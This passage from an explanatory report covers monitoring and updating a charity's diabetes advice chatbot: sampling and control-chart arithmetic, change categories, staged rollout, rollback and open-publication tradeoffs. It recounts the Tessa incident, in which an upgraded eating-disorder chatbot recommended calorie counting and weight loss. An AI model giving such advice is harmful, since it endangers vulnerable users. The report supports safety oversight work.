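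Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The flags are therefore useful for deciding which conversations to read first, but this ratio doesn't show how many poor ones they miss. Suppose the software flags 50 of 1,000 conversations, and 20% of the flagged and 5% of the unflagged ones are poor. The flags would catch 10 poor conversations and miss about 48. The paper reports no such totals and no count of harms. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

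### A monthly budget and a control chart

The diabetes team plans its clinicians' time for 2,000 conversations a month. All the figures are invented.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a random sample | 200 conversations | 16.7 |
| Have a second clinician read part of that sample | 40 conversations | 3.3 |
| Read extra conversations from the newest group or topic | 60 conversations | 5.0 |
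| Phone randomly chosen users about what they did | 100 calls | 10.0 |
| Review the month's results | One meeting | 4.0 |
| Read everything the automated judge flags | 80 conversations | 6.7 |
| Respond to urgent automated alerts | 40 alerts | 6.7 |
| Investigate patients' reports | 20 reports | 5.0 |
| Total | | 57.3 |

Reading every conversation would take 167 hours, not counting the work on alerts, calls and reports. If use grows to 20,000 conversations a month, the work in the first five rows can stay the same, because a random sample of 200 is about as precise for a large group as for a small one. The work in the last three rows grows tenfold, which raises the total to about 222 hours. The charity therefore limits the number of users to what its clinicians can handle. If money runs short, it lowers that limit and keeps the random sample the same size.

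The random sample measures the error rate, but it is a poor way to catch individual errors. If four of the month's 2,000 conversations contain a dangerous error, the sample has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Alerts, patients' reports and phone calls have to catch the rest. The calls can also reveal that someone misread a correct answer. The team phones patients rather than messaging them because messages are easy to ignore. In Google's study, an app notification after 14 days brought replies for only 95 of 866 conversations.

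A control chart helps the team judge whether a rise in errors is more than chance. Suppose 3% of conversations have usually contained an error that needed correcting. In a monthly sample of 200 conversations, the team would expect 6 with errors. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is the square root of 200 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 2.4. Many charts set the alarm three standard deviations above the expected number, which is 13.2 here, so the team would investigate if 14 conversations had errors. If the underlying error rate were still 3%, a monthly sample would reach that threshold by chance about once in 27 years.

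However, if the error rate doubles to 6%, the chart has only a 32% chance of triggering the alarm in a given month, so the team might take three months to notice. The team therefore adds a warning level at 11 errors, two standard deviations above the expected number. Reaching it doesn't pause the release, but clinicians read another 200 conversations that week. The warning has a 66% chance of being triggered in the first month after a doubling, and a 4% chance in a month when the error rate hasn't risen.

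Dangerous errors don't belong on this chart. A single one sets off the incident procedure, whatever the monthly average.

### When the assistant changes

If readers found no dangerous errors in a year of monthly samples, totaling 2,400 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors would be about 0.12%, before any correction for errors they missed. The bound applies only if the assistant stayed the same all year, which is unlikely.

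The AMIE study changed models after 50 chats, so the upper bound on the stop rate is 3% for both models together but 5.8% for either model alone. MATRI also changed models between its offline tests and its launch. Either change may have been an improvement, but we can't tell from the earlier results.

Changing the assistant's instructions can also affect its performance. Google's three chatbots used the same model and screen, and different instructions alone raised the share of comprehensive conversations from 50.6% to 67.2%. Another change could do as much harm. Changes to the source library are easier to overlook, because a revised leaflet looks like an obvious improvement. But if the new edition moves the warning about vomiting to another page, the assistant may no longer find it.

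The best-known example of a changed health chatbot is Tessa, which was designed to prevent eating disorders using replies its researchers had written in advance. In a randomised trial of 700 women, it reduced concerns about weight and shape. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered it to the public. In May 2023, while the charity was closing its human helpline, users published conversations in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing a pound or two a week, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The charity withdrew Tessa within a day or so. Cass, the company that hosted it, told NPR that a systems upgrade the year before had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The charity said it had not known about the change. The trial had tested the scripted chatbot, so its results did not apply to the version that gave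 diet advice.

The diabetes project sorts changes by how much of the earlier evidence they could overturn.

| Change | Examples | What the team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It only reduces exposure | Closing a topic, returning to an earlier version | Makes the change at once and reviews it afterwards |
| It affects one topic | A revised leaflet, new wording for missed tablets | Reruns all the offline tests, and the pharmacist checks the topic by hand |
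| It could affect any answer | A new model, new general instructions, a new way of searching the leaflets | Reruns the offline tests, recalibrates the judge, and returns to live supervision for 100 conversations |
| It goes beyond what the protocol and consent form cover | Insulin, another language, a group the trial excluded | Starts a new trial, with new approvals |

If the team can't agree on which row applies, it uses the stricter one. After five single-topic changes, it treats the next change as one that could affect any answer, because small edits add up.

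After a hundred supervised conversations with no problems, the upper bound on the rate of problems is still 3%, which is too high to switch everybody at once. The team gives the new version to a random tenth of consenting users for a month, and clinicians read all of the roughly 200 conversations. If they find no problems either, the bound falls to 1%. The other users keep the old version, so the team can also compare the two fairly. Similarly, at the Brussels hospital, staff known as champions try each new model in clinical work before the hospital approves or rejects it. Grow Therapy tests new instructions on simulated conversations, then compares them with the current ones among real clients.

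### Rollback and open publication

The team keeps a complete copy of each old version, records which version gave each answer, and practises rolling back to the previous version every three months. Rolling back can reintroduce an old danger, so if the previous version predates a new warning about dapagliflozin, the team also has to stop the assistant from answering questions about that drug. If the company that hosts the model has retired the old version, the only safe choice is to switch the assistant off.

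The charity can shut down an assistant on its own server within minutes, but it can't recall published software. If a clinic in another country has downloaded the code or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that copy keeps running after the charity deletes the original. The charity may not know that the copy exists, and it has no phone numbers for the patients who use it.

There is still a strong case for publishing. Outsiders can look for faults that the team missed, and people whose language no company serves can build their own version. People can also keep using the assistant if the charity closes. Open weights also keep some evidence valid for longer. The Brussels hospital runs Qwen3-235B, a model with published weights, on its own server, so no supplier can change it overnight and no patient data have to leave the hospital's network to reach it. The server cost $400,000,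 though Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models can run on equipment costing less than $50,000. If the assistant is mostly a public model with a page of instructions, keeping that page secret protects few people, because anyone can write another.

A community can also publish some parts and hold back others. Test cases, hazard lists, review forms and failed results can help other projects without putting an untested assistant in front of patients. Epic, though not an open-source company, announced in December that it had put a tool for grading AI-written patient summaries in its public repository. Code that runs the assistant carries more risk, particularly if it comes ready to use and with a charity's name on it. Weights that the community has trained on medical advice are the hardest to justify releasing early, because nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded.

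The invented project publishes its protocol, hazard list, results and all test cases except the hidden set. It releases the code after the gate at 1,000 people. The published code contains no leaflets and won't start until someone enters a responsible clinician's name and a phone number for patients. It checks the charity's server once a day for a recall notice. Any programmer could remove these safeguards, but a busy clinic would probably leave them in place. The charity keeps the assistant's name, and a clinic that changes the model or the leaflets can't use the name or cite the trial as evidence for its own version.

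If a dangerous fault appears, the charity can switch off its own service that evening, post a recall and email every registered clinic. But it cannot warn patients using a copy with the recall check removed.
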